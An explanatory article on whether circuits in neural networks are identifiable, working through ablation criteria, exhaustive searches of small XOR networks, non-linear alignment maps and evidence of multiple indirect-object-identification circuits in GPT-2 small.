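# Identifiability of circuits: must a behaviour of a neural network have one unique explanation?

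## What does it mean for a behaviour to have one circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a trained neural network produce what it does. Much of the work consists of finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the part producing a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers usually write about *the* circuit for a task, which assumes that there is only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) collected such phrases from six papers and knew of no work on circuits that stated this assumption.

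The assumption that a behaviour has one circuit can fail. Searches often find several different circuits that pass the same tests, and researchers disagree about whether this is a defect in the explanations or a fact about the networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one the evidence supports under fixed standards of validity.

### Circuits and the tests for them

Most recent work on circuits concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from one word position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and blocks pass information to one another through the residual stream, a running sum that each reads from and adds to. A transformer is naturally drawn as a graph whose nodes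 are these components, with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output, and a circuit is a subgraph of this graph.

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for this task. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a group called name mover heads copies the remaining name to the output. They measured success by the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the two names, which averages 3.56 for the whole network.

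Researchers test a proposal like this by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and seeing how the output changes. They can set the contribution to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on another input. Later components may rely on an earlier one's typical value, so setting it to zero can do damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues therefore used averages, taken over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurs twice but preserves the information about the sentence's grammar.

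A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is turned off. It is necessary if the behaviour disappears when the circuit is turned off and everything else runs. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) gives these definitions alongside three older criteria from Wang and colleagues: faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

Faithfulness is a graded form of sufficiency. If F(M) is the full network's average score and F(C) is the circuit's average score when run alone, the circuit is more faithful the closer |F(M) − F(C)| is to zero. The gap for the 26 heads was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the network's score. A circuit that scores higher than the full network also counts as less faithful the larger the gap. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which still uses the three criteria, reports a set of 189 heads that does better alone than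 the full network.

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the network uses, so Wang and colleagues also test for completeness. They imagine a network that runs two identical, separate circuits and joins their results with an OR. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful, yet the network uses both. The completeness test removes the same components from the circuit C and the network M and compares their scores again. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where ∖ means "without". If C is one of the twin circuits and K is all of C, the circuit is empty and fails while the network still works through the other twin, so the test reveals the omission. A large circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Their own circuit passed when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but a search for bad cases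 found subsets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the network's original score.

The minimality criterion is meant to keep unnecessary components out of the circuit. Removing each component must make a real difference, at least when certain other components have already been removed.

An interchange intervention replaces an internal value with the value it takes on a different input. This tests what the value does, which makes it more precise than switching parts off. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, activation patching, as three runs: one on a normal prompt, one on a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information, and one that repeats either prompt with a single component's value copied from the other run. Putting a corrupted value into the normal run ("noising") tests whether the component is necessary, and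 putting a normal value into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient.

### Identifiability, from statistics to explanations

The term "identifiability" comes from statistics. Suppose that y = (a + b)x, and that y is always measured to be five times x. Then a + b must be 5, but a = 2 and b = 3 fits the data as well as a = 4 and b = 1, and more measurements would not help. Only the sum is identifiable. *Parameter identifiability and input-output equations* (2020) considers a similar system, which grows at the rate (a + b)x, and suggests replacing the sum with a single parameter c, which the data can determine.

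Unlike the statistician in this story, someone studying a neural network can set a to zero and see what b does alone. That solves the problem here, but identifiability also depends on what one is trying to identify, and an explanation of a network is more complicated than a number.

Méloux and colleagues divide an explanation of a behaviour into a "where", the part of the network that produces the behaviour, and a "what", the algorithm that part carries out. Either can fail to be unique. For example, different algorithms can compute XOR, the function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm first computes Q, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and then outputs 1 if Q is 1 and at least one input is 1. Another computes R, which is 1 if only the left input is 1, and S, which is 1 if only the right input is 1, and outputs 1 if either R or S is 1. Both algorithms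 give the same output for each of the four possible inputs, so observing outputs alone cannot distinguish them.

An interchange intervention can tell them apart. Suppose a neuron carries either Q or R, but we don't know which. Run the network on (1, 1), but give the neuron the value it takes on (0, 0). If it carries Q, its value changes from 0 to 1 and the output should become 1. If it carries R, its value stays at 0 and so should the output. Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score for such tests, is the share of all input pairs for which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output after the swap.

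An explanation with a perfect score may still not be unique, because different neurons in the same network can support different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues found examples when they searched very small networks exhaustively. They count two explanations as incompatible if both are meant to explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A coarse and a fine description of the same computation therefore don't conflict.

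*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the idea mathematically. An interpretability task consists of a distribution μ of questions about the network (such as "what would it output if this part were off?"), a class of admissible explanations, and a measure D of error. The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the questions, L(e) = E[D(true answer, answer given by e)]. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences declared harmless in advance. Under this definition, identifiability depends on both the network and the task, so the same network may have a unique explanation for one set of questions and several for another.

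### A network with four components

A hypothetical network has components A, B, C and D, which contribute 2, 2, 1 and 1 to a total. The behaviour occurs whenever the total is at least 2. When all four components are running, the total is 6.

A and B each reach 2 alone, so {A} and {B are both sufficient. C and D each fall short alone but reach 2 together, so {C, D} is also sufficient. These are the minimal sufficient sets, because removing any component from one of them leaves a total below 2, and every other sufficient set contains at least one of them. No single component is necessary, since removing just A or just B leaves a total of 4, and removing just C or just D leaves 5. The behaviour stops only when the total falls below 2, so the smallest removals that stop it are {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}.

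| Proposed circuit | Total with only the circuit on | Total with only the circuit off | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 2 | 4 | yes | no | no |
| {B} | 2 | 4 | yes | no | no |
| {C, D} | 2 | 4 | yes | no | no |
| {A, B} | 4 | 2 | yes | no | no |
| {A, B, C} | 5 | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| {A, B, D} | 5 | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| {A, B, C, D} | 6 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |

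Each of the two smallest removals takes at least one member from every minimal sufficient set. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the general result. If adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, then a smallest set that shares a member with every faithful circuit is also a smallest set whose removal blocks the behaviour. Under the same condition, a smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. The condition is restrictive because GPT-2 small has heads that make the correct name less likely, and adding one of them to a circuit can lower its score.

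Even when every contribution in the four-component network is known exactly, the question of which smallest part is enough to produce the behaviour has three right answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, where several causal pathways each suffice. It distinguishes this from underspecification, where several models fit the available data and nothing shows which of them has the causes right.

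Stricter standards change the count. Asking for a circuit that is both sufficient and necessary eliminates {A}, {B} and {C, D}, but leaves {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} with nothing to choose between them. Completeness eliminates these too. Remove A and B from {A, B, C} and from the whole network: the circuit is down to C, with a total of 1, while the network still has C and D and reaches 2. Only the full set passes. It passes the minimality test as well, since each component makes the difference in some state of damage, so the three criteria together do pick out a unique circuit here. The price is that the circuit is the whole network, and a bare list of its members leaves out which combinations work. The rule "A, or B, or both C and D" contains that information, and it too is unique, because it follows from what happens under the sixteen possible on–off settings. (The contributions themselves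 are not. Values of 3, 3, 1 and 1 would produce the same behaviour in all sixteen.)

The measure of behaviour matters just as much. {A} matches the network perfectly if a researcher checks only whether the behaviour occurs, but if the researcher measures the total, {A} reaches a third of the network's score and only the full set matches it. Among real studies, Wang and colleagues compare average logit differences, whereas others count how often the right answer scores higher than the wrong one.

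Automated searches hide the existence of multiple circuits because each run returns only one. Hadad and colleagues describe the standard greedy procedure, which starts from the whole network, tries to delete each component in turn and keeps every deletion that preserves the behaviour. If the procedure tries the components in the order A, B, C, D, it deletes A and B and ends with {C, D}, but if it tries them in the reverse order, it ends with {A}.

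Tests of one component at a time do no better. Noising identifies no components here, because the network still produces the behaviour after any single removal. Denoising, which restores one component to a silenced network, identifies A and B but misses C and D, because each works only with the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses circuits as logic gates of this sort and concludes that denoising cannot fully recover an AND gate.

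### Three ways to have several circuits

When a search returns two different circuits for one behaviour, the network may be in any of three conditions.

A behaviour may have parallel mechanisms, which are all active at once and each enough to produce it. A and B are an example, since both contribute 2 whenever the network runs. Philosophers also call this overdetermination.

A network may have a backup mechanism for a behaviour, which contributes little until something else is damaged. Suppose that mechanism B contributes nothing while A is working, but contributes 2 once A is removed. A study of the intact network would find no role for B. Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. This kind of recovery is called self-repair. It makes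 every ablation harder to interpret, because the damaged network no longer works as the intact one did.

Alternatively, the candidate circuits may all describe one underlying computation and differ only in what the search kept. Suppose one search returns {A, C} and another returns {A, D}. The two sets share only one of the three components involved, yet A alone performs the computation in both. Makou and colleagues argue that something similar happened in their experiments on copying, where circuits extracted from common and from rare words had different connections but showed no reliable sign of different computations. They compare this to what biologists call degeneracy, in which structurally different parts can do the same job. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found circuits with little overlap, but they interpreted their results as several mechanisms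 at work in the undamaged network. Low overlap between two circuits is compatible with either interpretation, so deciding between them takes further tests.

Two networks trained separately on the same task may solve it differently, as two animals may produce the same movement with differently tuned nerve cells, but each network could still have exactly one circuit. If one network contained only A and another only C and D, the behaviour would have a unique explanation in each. A researcher who generalised from one network to the other would be wrong, but the error would not show that either network's circuit was unidentifiable.

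### The dispute

Some researchers hold that an explanation explains little if it is not unique. An explanation of how a network does something is a claim about what happens inside it, and two incompatible claims cannot both be true. If both pass the tests, the tests have not established either, and which one gets published depends on accidents such as the order of a search or the choice of prompts. Explanations that agree on the data at hand may also make different predictions on new inputs, where people most want to rely on them. On this view, a researcher who believes that the network runs one particular algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives before calling it "the circuit".

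Others reply that redundancy is normal in large networks, as it is in brains, and that a true account of a redundant network must include it. Chen and colleagues regard non-uniqueness as a normal feature of language models, and each circuit a search finds as one of many valid realisations. If so, requiring a single circuit would force researchers to leave out something real. On a more pragmatic version of the reply, which Méloux and colleagues describe without committing themselves to it, an explanation only has to let people predict and control the network, so a rival that does this equally well is no objection to it.

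Both sides can claim to want faithful explanations, because "faithful" has two senses. In the technical literature, a circuit is faithful if its output matches the network's. {A} is faithful to the four-component network in this sense if the measure is whether the behaviour occurs. In the everyday sense, a faithful account describes what is in the network, including the redundancy, so an account that mentions only A falls short because it leaves out B, C and D. The nearest technical term for this second sense is "completeness".

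## How many explanations fit a small network that can be searched completely?

A search for circuits in a language model covers a tiny share of the possibilities, so failing to find a second circuit is weak evidence that none exists. In a network of a few neurons, a computer can test every possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues trained small multi-layer perceptrons to compute XOR, then checked every candidate explanation against criteria that interpretability researchers already use. These perceptrons are standalone networks rather than blocks inside a transformer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applies a fixed non-linear function to it.

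An explanation in these experiments is a set of logic gates together with a place in the network for each gate.

### Starting from the circuit or from the algorithm

Researchers can look for such an explanation in two orders, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what" and "what-then-where". In the first, a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its parts compute. In the second, a researcher writes down an algorithm that would solve the task and then looks for places in the network that behave like the algorithm's variables.

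The circuit-first order needs a test for the circuit and a test for its interpretation. The test for the circuit is circuit error:

circuit error = (inputs on which the circuit and the network give different answers) / (all inputs)

XOR has only four inputs. A perfect circuit matches the network's output on all four, and a circuit that differs only on (1, 1) has an error of 1/4.

The interpretation holds if it maps neurons to gates consistently. Neurons take continuous values and gates take only 0 or 1, so the researcher has to decide which values of each neuron count as 1. The resulting label of neuron n is β(n). If neurons p and q feed into n, then reading n as a gate g is consistent when β(n) = g(β(p), β(q)) on every input.

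For example, a circuit with inputs a and b computes XOR if it has two hidden neurons, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), and outputs h₁ − 2h₂. On the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), h₁ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, while h₂ takes the values 0, 0, 0 and 1. If values of h₁ above 0.5 count as 1, then h₁ is an OR gate, h₂ is an AND gate, and the output is "h₁ and not h₂", which is correct on all four inputs. If only values above 1.5 count as 1, h₁ becomes an AND gate too. Both neurons are then labelled 0 on (0, 0) and (0, 1), but the output is 0 on the first input and 1 on the second. This interpretation fails because a gate can't give different outputs for the same labels.

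The algorithm-first order relies on interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, the score for swaps introduced earlier. If the base is the input that the network runs on, and the source is the input that supplies the swapped values, then:

IIA = (base–source pairs on which the algorithm predicts the network's output) / (all base–source pairs)

The four XOR inputs make 16 such pairs. Of the two XOR algorithms described earlier, one combines Q ("not both inputs are 1") with "at least one input is 1", and the other combines R ("only the left input is 1") with S ("only the right input is 1"). Suppose a neuron carries Q, and the rest of the network outputs 1 when Q is 1 and at least one base input is 1. The hypothesis that the neuron carries Q predicts all 16 outputs correctly, while the hypothesis that it carries R predicts 10, an IIA of 62.5%. The R hypothesis fails, for example, when the base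 is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0). Q is 1 on both inputs, so the network still outputs 1, but R drops from 1 to 0, so the R algorithm predicts 0. IIA can therefore rule out a wrong hypothesis about a neuron.

### What the search found

In one trained XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with no error. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, giving about 45,500 pairs of a circuit and an interpretation.

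Starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for it in the network did not give a unique explanation either. The search covered only two algorithms and counted only minimal mappings, meaning those with no unnecessary neurons. It still found 159 with perfect IIA, so at least one of the two algorithms must fit the network in 80 or more ways. Uniqueness failed at every stage: several circuits reproduced the behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, more than one algorithm fitted the network, and a single algorithm fitted it in several places.

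Two algorithms can both get a perfect score on a test that is able to tell them apart, and a hypothetical network helps show how. Its first layer has three neurons, which carry the left input, the right input and Q. Its second layer has two neurons. One carries R, which is 1 when the left input and Q are both 1, and the other carries S, which is 1 when the right input and Q are both 1. The network outputs 1 if either R or S is 1.

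Swapping values in the second layer has exactly the effects that the R-and-S algorithm predicts. Swapping Q in the first layer has exactly the effects that the Q algorithm predicts. The new value of Q feeds into both R and S, so the output is 1 if Q is 1 and at least one input is 1. The two neurons that carry the inputs together represent this algorithm's "at least one". Both algorithms therefore have an IIA of 100%.

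These explanations are incompatible by Méloux and colleagues' definition, since they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour. But the network computes Q and then uses it to compute R and S, so a slightly longer description includes both algorithms. A researcher who published only one of them would have left out a layer, which is a milder mistake than describing a computation the network doesn't perform.

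### Whether the counts exaggerate

We can't tell from the totals alone how many of the explanations really disagree, because lists like these grow quickly even when the entries don't differ in substance.

One computation can appear on the list many times, because some circuits contain others. If a perfect circuit leaves out five connections that make no difference to any of its four answers, adding any combination of them gives another perfect circuit, so the same computation appears 2⁵ = 32 times. Circuit error does not penalise size, so it does not exclude the larger copies. These 32 circuits are multiple descriptions of one computation, not parallel mechanisms.

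Nesting probably doesn't account for all of the XOR network's multiple explanations. The blog post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a similar search of a small Boolean network, in which stricter tests picked out one set of neurons but left several ways of connecting them tied, some of which did not contain one another. For the XOR network, it would be more informative to count the minimal circuits that have no parts in common. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) makes a similar count for groups of neurons in language models.

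Relabelling a neuron's values can also multiply interpretations. In the circuit with h₁ and h₂, a researcher could let the *low* value of h₂ count as 1. The neuron h₂ then computes "not both" instead of "both", and the output gate changes from "h₁ and not h₂" to "h₁ and h₂". Each step of one version translates into a step of the other, so the two are the same claim about the network in different notation. With six hidden neurons, each interpretation would have 2⁶ = 64 such versions, and a count that allows relabelling would include them all.

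Whether two algorithms for XOR are really rivals depends on whether their intermediate steps translate into one another. Logical equivalence is not enough to dismiss the rivalry, because all algorithms for XOR give the same outputs for the same inputs. "Both" and "not both" translate into one another, but Q and R do not, because Q has the same value on (0, 1) and (1, 0) while R distinguishes them, and R has the same value on (0, 0) and (1, 1) while Q distinguishes those.

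The 159 mappings are less open to these doubts because they are minimal and come from just two algorithms. But two mappings may still differ in only one neuron, and if one layer passes a value unchanged to the next, a researcher can locate the same variable in either layer.

The experiments therefore support only a modest conclusion, that an explanation can score perfectly on the standard criteria without being the only one that does. This is still awkward for anyone who writes about *the* circuit, but it does not mean that this small network has 85 or 159 separate ways of computing XOR.

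### Wider networks, more tasks

XOR is unusually easy because it has only four inputs, and a network with a few spare neurons may have many ways of getting them right. Méloux and colleagues therefore varied the network and its training to see whether more than one explanation would still fit.

Widening the network raised the median number of valid explanations from 38 to 910,000 by one count and from 8 to 3,700 by another. Some of this growth is inevitable, because each additional neuron brings new connections to include or leave out, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Exhaustive search therefore becomes less useful in wider networks, where it also takes more computation, but a median of 910,000 doesn't mean that these networks contain hundreds of thousands of mechanisms.

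Training one network on more tasks at once, up to four, instead reduced the number of explanations, but not to one. A plausible reason is that each extra task uses some of the network's spare capacity, so fewer neurons can be freely included in or left out of an explanation. Méloux and colleagues also trained networks with noise and varied the loss cutoff, the level of error at which training stops. Multiple explanations remained in both cases, so the problem isn't just caused by stopping training too early or by using four noise-free inputs.

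They also searched part of a network that classifies images of handwritten digits, and found 3,209 valid circuits. XOR has only four possible inputs, but a digit classifier has to handle far more, so a small number of test inputs can't be the only reason that so many circuits pass. As with XOR, it is unclear how many of these circuits are variations on a few core ones.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, examines when multiple circuits arise. It too describes experiments with small multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean tasks, and it confirms that larger hidden layers lead to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage sparsity, meaning that the network works with fewer active parts, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. One was L1 regularisation, which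 penalises the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights and so pushes many of them to zero. The other was orthogonalisation, which pushes vectors inside the network towards right angles so that they overlap less. One might have expected a stronger correlation, since a network with fewer working connections has less room for alternative circuits.

Task complexity strongly predicted how many explanations fit a network. As tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits.

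This agrees with the multi-task result on the number of circuits. More circuits pass when a network is trained on a simple task or on only one task. Spare capacity would explain both findings and the effect of width.

The "one causal pathway" finding is harder to fit in. If simple tasks lead to a single pathway, harder tasks presumably allow several, so a network under more pressure would have fewer redundant circuits but more distinct routes from input to output. Nothing in the multi-task result suggests such an increase in routes. The two findings need not contradict each other, because adding a second task is different from making one task harder, and the number of valid explanations is not the number of pathways. But "non-uniqueness" evidently covers at least two quantities, and one can rise while the other falls. For example, a network with fifty circuits and one pathway has a badly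 underdetermined circuit diagram but quite possibly a single mechanism.

### What if the algorithm can be anywhere?

Méloux and colleagues could list every place in the XOR networks where a variable might be. In larger networks, a variable may be spread across many neurons, each of which also takes part in other computations. Researchers look for it with an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. For an interchange intervention, they apply the map, replace some of the new coordinates with their values from the source input, undo the map and let the network continue. The standard method, distributed alignment search, looks for the map with the best IIA by training it to make the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's.

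How complicated may the map be? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite strings of text is.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
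- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network is large enough to have a place for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues think that these are reasonable for real networks, though they acknowledge that the second and third can fail.

Roughly, the theorem holds because a sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself, with the network supplying little more than a record of the input and a way of producing the output. Different inputs produce different activations in each layer, so the map can identify the input from the activations. It can then compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have and put it in the coordinates that the researcher will swap. After the swap, the inverse map turns the altered coordinates back into activations.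 Each output can be produced by some activations, so the inverse map can return ones that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, because a proof that they exist doesn't mean that anyone would find one in practice. They compared three kinds: identity maps, which leave the neurons as they are; linear maps, which in effect rotate the activation space; and non-linear maps, which are small invertible neural networks. One task, hierarchical equality, was to take four vectors and decide whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" is the same as the answer to "are the last two equal?"

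Whether these equalities seemed to be available in the network's third and last layer depended on the choice of map. IIA for algorithms that compute them fell substantially in that layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

The results on language models were starker. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models released at many sizes and stages of training. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name, as in Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, and the algorithm had one inner variable for whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the sizes they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every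 size. These untrained models can't do the task, which violates the theorem's last assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. In the largest model, which began to master the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map had almost perfect IIA from the start of training, while the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

Even non-linear maps reached only about 50% IIA for one hierarchical equality algorithm, which copies the first vector and computes the answer from it, apparently because the maps were too small. IIA was also low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the map's training data, because the map had learned something about particular names rather than a general rule that the model follows.

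### What restricting the map assumes

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, but each restriction assumes something about how networks store information. Using the neurons as they are assumes that every variable has its own neurons. Using linear maps assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that information lies along directions in activation space. If the assumption is right, the restriction stops the map from doing the computation in the network's place. If it is wrong, a low score may only mean that the network stores the variable in another form, and the researcher will reject a correct algorithm. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Sutter and colleagues felt that the close match between the linear map's score and the model's performance favoured the linear hypothesis, but said they could not justify this intuition formally.

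Researchers disagree about how much the dilemma matters in practice. Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical paper about what it takes for a brain or a network to carry out an algorithm, accepts that small recurrent networks encode some concepts this way, but notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. This somewhat supports the use of linear maps, but researchers mostly search with linear tools, so they would be slow to find such a variable.

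The same paper accepts the theorem, and even accepts that a network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, but argues that not every true claim of this sort is an explanation. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, and we say that the child does it by labelling each pair "same" or "different" and comparing the labels. We would then expect the child to cope when arrows replace the faces in the pictures, and would withdraw the explanation if the child failed. On this view, an alignment should likewise predict what the network does on inputs that were not used to find it, so the map that failed on new names is not an explanation. The paper also cites some evidence in favour of linear maps, from work in which variables found with them helped to predict how models behave on variants of a task.

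Requiring generalisation is sensible and would rule out the most contrived alignments. But it would not obviously rule out either of the two algorithms for the hypothetical XOR network above, because both correctly predict the result of every possible swap.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that even a linear map can align a network with an algorithm it doesn't run. This requires only a direction in the activations that separates the inputs in some way and an unrelated direction that steers the output. Suppose that g records the gender of a sentence's subject, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and that the next verb is singular when another quantity, n, is negative and plural when it is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so n = −1 for both. The linear map u = g, v = n − g gives "the man" the values u = −1 and v = 0. If we replace its u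 with the value from "the woman", u = 1, and keep v = 0, then converting back gives n = u + v = 1, and the verb becomes plural. The network then appears to choose between "is" and "are" by the subject's gender, but only because the map has connected two directions that the network keeps separate.

The same thing can happen with a plausible algorithm. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that language models do something similar. Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Rotations alone could not align the model with the carrying algorithm, but a map that could also stretch and skew just two dimensions produced strong results. When the researchers deleted those two dimensions, the model's accuracy on sums barely changed,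 from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model's accuracy evidently depended little on the "carry" that the map had found, although self-repair might have hidden some of the damage.

They also proved a version of the result for pure rotations, under stricter conditions. Spurious alignments of this kind add to the number of explanations that pass, so some of the competing explanations may describe nothing the network does. And, as Sutter and colleagues point out, an alignment could be the only one that passes and still be spurious.

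## Do language models also have several circuits for one task?

Nobody can search a language model exhaustively. The graph that Chen and colleagues use for GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, each of which a circuit can include or leave out, so it has 2³²⁵⁰⁰ subgraphs. Researchers have to look for a second circuit using less computation, and three studies from 2026 did so. Chen and colleagues repeated an automated search while penalising it for reusing edges. Makou and colleagues ran one search method on many different sets of words. Yavuz looked at only 12 neurons at a time, few enough to test every combination. Each study found several candidates for one behaviour, but the researchers disagree about what the candidates are.

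Chen and colleagues worked mainly with indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task from Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small. Given "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to", the model should continue with "Jason", the indirect object of "gave". Half of the sentences use this name order, called ABBA (Jason, Dustin, Dustin, Jason). The other half use BABA, as in "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to", where the answer is "Justin". A circuit gets a sentence right if it gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name, so random guessing would score 50%.

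### Penalising overlap

Chen and colleagues tested what they call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, the assumption that each of a model's abilities comes from a unique, or nearly unique, mechanism inside it.

They started from an existing search method, DiscoGP. It gives every edge e an adjustable number l(e), and σ(l(e)), which lies between 0 and 1, is roughly the probability of keeping that edge. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, then adjusts all these numbers to make a sum of penalties as small as possible. One penalty grows when the circuit gets the task wrong, another when it has many edges, and another when the rest of the network can still do the task without it. Chen and colleagues added a penalty for overlap:

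overlap penalty = (1/|E|) × Σ σ(l(e)), summed over the edges e of circuits already found

Here |E| is the number of edges in the graph. When the search ends, every edge is either on or off, and an edge that is off passes on zero. Chen and colleagues use the term "sheaf" for a circuit that can do the task under these conditions.

For IOI, they report two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, each under 4% of the network. Both get every sentence right. The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that occur in either, an overlap of 4.1%. On grammar tests and a task of completing Python documentation, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit scored above 91%.

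The 4.1% overlap is about twice what chance would produce, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share around 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. Without the penalty, two IOI runs with different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%, so much of the separation came from the penalty. The circuits differ mostly in how they connect components rather than in which components they use. Each uses about 70% of the network's components, and 64% of the components found in either circuit are in both.

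The next experiment ran 20 searches per task. The IOI circuits averaged about 930 edges and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges occurred in all 20. An intersection can only shrink as more sets are added, and 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The random sets would also cover about 14,000 different edges between them, whereas the 20 circuits covered 7,382, less than a quarter of the network, so the searches were returning to the same region.

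### A path of three edges

The 11 common edges alone get over 90% of the sentences right. Chen and colleagues searched among them for the smallest circuit that still worked, and found one with three edges and an accuracy of 86.7%. These edges form a single path from the word embeddings to the first MLP block, then to an attention head near the end of the network, and then to the output.

All 20 circuits contain the 11 edges, so they all contain this path. Removing the path's three edges lowers the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%, barely better than guessing. The path therefore looks like a mechanism that all the circuits share.

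Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no edge is indispensable, because the full network still scores at least 99.8% after losing any one of the three. They also found good circuits that avoid all three edges, but only when the search was limited to ABBA sentences or to BABA sentences.

The evidence from separate word orders is weaker than it looks, because splitting the task makes it easier. The answer is always the first of the two names in ABBA sentences and the second in BABA sentences. A circuit could therefore score perfectly on either order alone without detecting which name is repeated, which is the ability IOI is meant to test. When the two orders were mixed, a search that excluded the three edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

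The three-edge circuit can do the task even though its attention head can't select which positions to read. A head normally compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position to select positions, then copies "values" from them. The three-edge circuit supplies only the values. The queries and keys are all zeros, so the head must weight every position equally, and a name that occurs twice counts twice. If the head raised the score of each name it read, the repeated name would score highest and the circuit would usually be wrong. The head must therefore lower the scores, reducing the score of "Dustin", which occurs twice, by twice as much as that of "Jason".

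This inference from the wiring fits what Wang and colleagues reported. The head appears to be one of the few that, in the intact network, attend to the correct name and make it *less* likely. If so, the smallest circuit for IOI uses this head to get the right answer by a crude tally of names. The circuit is sufficient in the technical sense, but it would be a poor description of how GPT-2 small does the task.

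### Must such circuits exist?

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that large networks will have faithful circuits with little overlap. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the output scores, so a circuit's effect is the sum over its edges. Different sets of numbers often have the same sum, as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 do, and with enough edges such matches become unavoidable.

To make this exact, suppose a test records D numbers, such as one score for each of D prompts, and no edge changes any of them by more than B. A circuit with s edges can then change each number by at most sB in either direction. Cut this range into steps of size δ, and the possible results fall into at most K cells, where

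K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

There are C(E, s) circuits, one for each way to choose s of the E edges. If C(E, s) is larger than K, at least two circuits fall in the same cell, so their effects differ by at most δ on every number. A cell with enough circuits must also contain two that share few edges, because only a limited number of circuits can share many edges with any given one.

The last step shows when similar scores guarantee identical answers. Suppose the full network always scores its top answer at least γ above every other answer. If each of a circuit's scores differs from the network's by less than γ/2, the gap between that answer and any other shrinks by less than γ, so the circuit gives the same answer.

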